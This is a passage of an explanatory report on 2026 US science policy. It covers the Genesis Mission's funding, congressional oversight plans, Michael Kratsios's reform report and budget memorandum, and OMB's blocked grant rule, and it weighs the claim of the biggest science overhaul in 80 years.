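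A law would make it harder for a future president to end the mission, but it would not guarantee money. Widder, a career advocate for NSF, counts four times in 20 years when Congress authorised doubling the agency's budget. Congress never provided the money, and after inflation NSF's 2026 budget is about the same as its 2006 budget.

### What the new House majority plans

Democrats won control of the House in November 2026 and will take over its committees in January. Lofgren, who is expected to lead the Science Committee, plans to investigate the administration's handling of research money and to write laws that leave agencies less freedom to move it. She wants Congress to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026). Deborah Ross of North Carolina, another Democrat on the committee, said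 agencies should have "much less discretion".

The investigations could start quickly, because a majority can issue subpoenas. The committee could require Kratsios to explain Grand Research Challenges and ask DOE which budget lines paid for the 278 projects. Lofgren is already in a dispute with DOE over cancelled awards. In October she warned Energy Secretary Chris Wright of consequences if he kept avoiding her questions about them, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations* (2026).

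Lofgren told Curwood and Doering (2026, *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?*) that her other concerns include the Environmental Protection Agency and climate science, so Genesis will have to compete for the committee's attention. One dispute has eased since the election, because NSF has dropped, for now, its plan to adopt the White House's proposed changes to grantmaking (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*).

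New laws will take longer. The Science Committee can set rules for research programmes, but the appropriations committees decide how much money those programmes get. Any bill needs the Senate's approval and either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump would probably resist a bill that limited his control over spending, though he would find it harder to veto the same limits in a spending bill needed to keep the government open.

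The new majority may object less to Genesis than to how the administration has financed it. Lofgren named AI, quantum technology and fusion as her priorities for legislation, and all three are central to the mission. At the July hearing she said the committee did not disagree with some of the large projects Kratsios wanted. One possible compromise would be to give Genesis its own budget line with a fixed annual amount. Gil would get some of the permanence he has asked for, and nuclear physicists could see whether Congress had funded the mission with new money or with money taken from their field.

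## Is this the biggest overhaul of federal science in 80 years?

So far, this is not the biggest overhaul of federal science in 80 years. The White House made a narrower claim, which was about a policy report, not the Genesis Mission's $5 billion. That report and the budget memorandum attached to it are mostly advice to federal agencies. A separate proposal to give political appointees the final say on research grants could change federal science much more, but Congress has blocked it until 11 December 2026.

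### Where the claim comes from

On 21 July, the day before the Genesis summit, Michael Kratsios published *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report to the President. In *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026), the White House called it the "first comprehensive rethinking" of American science and technology in over 80 years. The White House was comparing it with *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which the engineer Vannevar Bush wrote in 1945.

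A day later, Stan's article ran under a headline that linked the $5 billion to the "biggest federal science overhaul in 80 years". The headline replaced "rethinking" with "overhaul" and made a claim about a document seem to describe a spending programme.

Kratsios's report recommends expanding the Genesis Mission, and UIDP calls the mission the first major test of his approach. But President Trump began the mission eight months before the report came out. The first awards also don't fit well with the report's leading recommendation, to put individual scientists ahead of established institutions, since universities and national laboratories lead 255 of the 278 projects.

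### What Bush proposed

Bush ran the government's research effort during the Second World War. President Roosevelt signed the letter that led to Bush's report in November 1944, according to *A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP, 2026). Bush argued that the country needed basic research, which aims to understand nature without a particular product in mind, and that private sources would not pay for enough of it. He proposed a new agency, guided by scientists, to fund research and scholarships, with a first-year budget of $33.5 million.

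The agency took five years to create. President Truman vetoed the first bill in 1947 because it would have let a part-time board, rather than the President, choose the director. Congress passed a compromise in 1950 that founded the National Science Foundation (NSF) and let the President appoint the director and the board. In its first full year NSF had $3.5 million, about a tenth of what Bush had wanted. By then the Navy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were already funding much of the military and medical research he had planned for it.

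The system that grew up around these agencies still supports most university science. A scientist proposes a project, other scientists review it, and the agency pays the university. The theory behind it, which later writers called the "linear model", is that universities make discoveries and companies turn them into products.

Kratsios praises Bush but argues that this model no longer fits. American companies now spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education combined. Discoveries also flow both ways between science and engineering, because engineering problems often raise new scientific questions.

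### What Kratsios wants to change

Kratsios would give more money directly to scientists. One model is an NSF fellowship that doctoral students can take with them if they change universities. Another is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives selected researchers roughly $10 million over seven years and asks for little reporting. He cites a study in which the institute's researchers produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists with federal funding. The difference may be due to money as well as freedom, since the institute's support comes to about $1.4 million a year, while a standard NIH grant typically provides $250,000.

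"Golden tickets" are meant to help unusual ideas get funded. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of ten. The first gets 7 from everyone, and the second gets 10, 9, 4, 4 and 3. A panel that goes by the average will choose the first, which averages 7 to the second's 6. With a golden ticket, the reviewer who gave the second proposal a 10 could champion it anyway. A private foundation in Denmark has tried this, and NSF is running a pilot. Kratsios does not report how the Danish projects turned out, but he suggests a good test, which is to assign golden tickets to some NIH panels at random and compare the research they fund.

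Companies would get more access to federal laboratories and more joint research centres with universities. Kratsios also wants to fund independent research organisations, such as the teams in NSF's X-Labs programme, for work that is too large for a university group and not profitable enough for a company.

His fourth target is overhead, the part of a grant that pays for a university's buildings, utilities and administration. At institutions with NIH funding, it averages more than 40 percent of direct research costs, yet many of them accept 10 to 15 percent from private funders. Kratsios acknowledges that some of the money pays for facilities scientists use every day, and he proposes no new rate. NIH tried to impose a 15 percent cap in 2025, but federal courts blocked it.

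### Is science slowing down?

The case for reform depends heavily on the claim that American science has become less productive. Kratsios notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has halved about every nine years since 1950, and that progress in computer chips takes far more researchers than it used to. In *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, Donovan (2026) considers the evidence for a general slowdown relatively weak.

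Even if the slowdown is real, these two examples are a weak argument against federal grantmaking. Drug companies and chipmakers do most of the research in them, and they don't choose their projects through NSF panels. The figures give little reason to expect that a larger role for companies would speed up progress. They also don't show that problems in universities eventually reach industry, which Kratsios could argue on the grounds that companies build on publicly funded discoveries.

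His evidence on working conditions is more relevant. The average age of scientists leading NIH projects rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. Researchers spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork, according to one study he cites. Funding agencies could do something about these problems whether or not science as a whole is slowing down.

### Supporters and critics

Republicans on the House Science Committee praised the report at the July hearing. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said the administration was refocusing research on excellence, accountability and results (李, 2026, *美呼吁对“僵化”的科学体系进行重大改革*, a Chinese-language summary of coverage in *Science*). Skinner saw "almost industrial policy" in the report but welcomed its support for regional innovation hubs.

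Democrats objected that money for AI, quantum technology and other commercial fields would crowd out basic research. The budget memorandum partly addresses this concern by telling agencies to raise the share of foundational research relative to later-stage development. However, it does not list the social sciences or climate research among the fields to favour.

Representative April McClain Delaney said researchers could not work without the infrastructure universities provide. She also feared that new research organisations might win money through their ties to the administration. Kratsios calls universities "essential" and says selection should be based purely on merit. Those assurances are less convincing because the administration is also trying to give its appointees control over individual grants.

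Other critics doubt that reform can succeed alongside the cuts to research. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist whom Trump dismissed from NSF's board, compared the plan to cutting down apple trees and expecting more apple pie. Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, expects officials to use the report to justify further cuts. Kratsios responds that agencies can get more from the money they have. Simplifying paperwork may achieve that, but it would not help a laboratory that loses its grant.

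### The budget memorandum

Kratsios and Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent the report's recommendations to agencies in the White House's annual memorandum on research priorities, for fiscal 2028. In the memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), they tell agencies to treat the Genesis Mission as a central priority.

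Most of the other instructions leave agencies some discretion. Agencies "should consider" fast grants, for example, and may use golden tickets "as appropriate". The memorandum does not mention overhead. Agencies still have some reason to follow its suggestions, because OMB reviews each agency's budget before the President sends it to Congress.

The firmest requirement applies to agencies with at least $3 billion for research in 2026. They had 90 days, until 19 October, to submit plans for new funding methods, talent programmes, studies of what works and closer ties with industry. The plans were supposed to cover spending in fiscal 2026, which ended 19 days before the deadline. Agencies do not have to publish them.

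Kratsios and Vought recommend that agencies set aside the full cost of long grants in the first year, which could sharply reduce the number of new grants for several years. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and starts 40 five-year grants annually, each worth $500,000 a year. Existing grants take up $80 million, leaving $20 million for new ones. That covers 40 new grants if the agency pays year by year, but only eight if it has to set aside $2.5 million for each. The number would recover over the next four years as the old grants ended, but many early-career scientists, who are among those Kratsios most wants to help, could miss out in the meantime.

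### Who would have the final say on grants

OMB proposed the grant rule on 29 May to carry out an executive order on grantmaking that Trump signed in August 2025. Under the rule, a political appointee would have to review every discretionary grant (one that an agency chooses to award) before the agency issued it. Peer review would be advisory, and appointees could not routinely approve what the reviewers recommended, according to the Biophysical Society.

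Agencies now adapt OMB's guidance through their own regulations, but the law firm Faegre Drinker explains that the new requirements would bind all of them directly. The rule would not cap overhead, but it might stop researchers from using grant money to publish their results, according to AACOM's *OMB Proposes Sweeping Changes to Federal Grants* (2026).

OMB says it wants to improve accountability and reduce the burden on recipients. The best argument for the rule is that voters can remove a president but not a review panel. At the July hearing, Kratsios also defended the change by saying that proposals for groundbreaking work had declined, Kovac reported, and he promised that NSF awards would still depend on merit.

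Critics reply that elected officials already set budgets and priorities, and that deciding on individual grants lets them reward allies and punish opponents. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) warns that the rule would politicise how grants are chosen and cancelled. In *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026), physicists say the rule's limits on international collaboration could exclude Americans from major discoveries. The public submitted almost half a million comments on the rule.

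The rule also fits badly with Kratsios's own proposals. In his report, he says elected officials should set the goals and scientists should design the research. An appointee who can reject any project could easily interfere in the design. A golden ticket would offer little protection, because the appointee could overrule the reviewer who used it. Another approval step would also make it harder to decide fast grants in under a month, which the memorandum recommends.

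Congress blocked the rule in the stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September. The Senate passed the bill by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Those margins overstate the opposition to the rule, since the bill also kept the government open. AIP's *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (2026) reports that Vought has said OMB will not apply the rule before 1 January. New rules normally take effect 30 days after publication, so if the block lapses on 11 December, the rule is more likely to take effect in mid-January.

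### Measuring the claim

The $5 billion is small next to the roughly $200 billion the government spends on research and development each year. It would be 2.5 percent of that if agencies spent it all in one year, or about 1.25 percent a year over two years. The roughly $250 million for the 278 projects is about 0.125 percent of a year's spending. The White House's proposed cut to NSF for 2027 is almost as large as the $5 billion.

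Size is not a sufficient test, though. NSF's $3.5 million in 1952 would be worth only about $45 million today, much less than the Genesis awards. NSF became important because a law made it permanent and Congress later gave it far more money. The measures of 2025 and 2026 have a weaker legal basis:

| Measure | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law founding NSF, 1950 | Binding until Congress changes it | In force |
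| Genesis executive order, 2025 | Binding on agencies, but any president can revoke it | In force |
| Kratsios's report, 2026 | None | Published |
| Budget memorandum, 2026 | Guidance, with a required action plan | In use for the 2028 budget |
| Grant rule, 2026 | Binding once final, until OMB replaces it or a court or Congress overturns it | Blocked until 11 December |

Some large reforms since 1945 also count against the claim. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress created NASA, and by the mid-1960s the agency accounted for more than 4 percent of federal spending. The $5 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of federal spending today. In 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act provided more than $50 billion for the semiconductor industry, mostly for factories. It also wrote into law the NSF directorate that now runs X-Labs and the golden ticket pilot.

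### What has changed since July

Little of what the report recommends has clearly begun because of it. Before the report, NSF had launched X-Labs and NIH had an office to study how well its funding works. The stopgap law also limits new programmes, which leaves agencies little room to try new kinds of grants.

Political control of grants may have changed more than the blocked rule suggests. NOTUS reported the view that the rule largely formalizes what the administration is already doing. The 2025 executive order behind the rule also remains in force, although NSF has paused its own plan to adopt the changes.

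The President's budget request for fiscal 2028, due in February 2027, will be the first to follow the memorandum. It should show whether agencies have moved money towards individual scientists and foundational research, or mainly towards the Genesis Mission.
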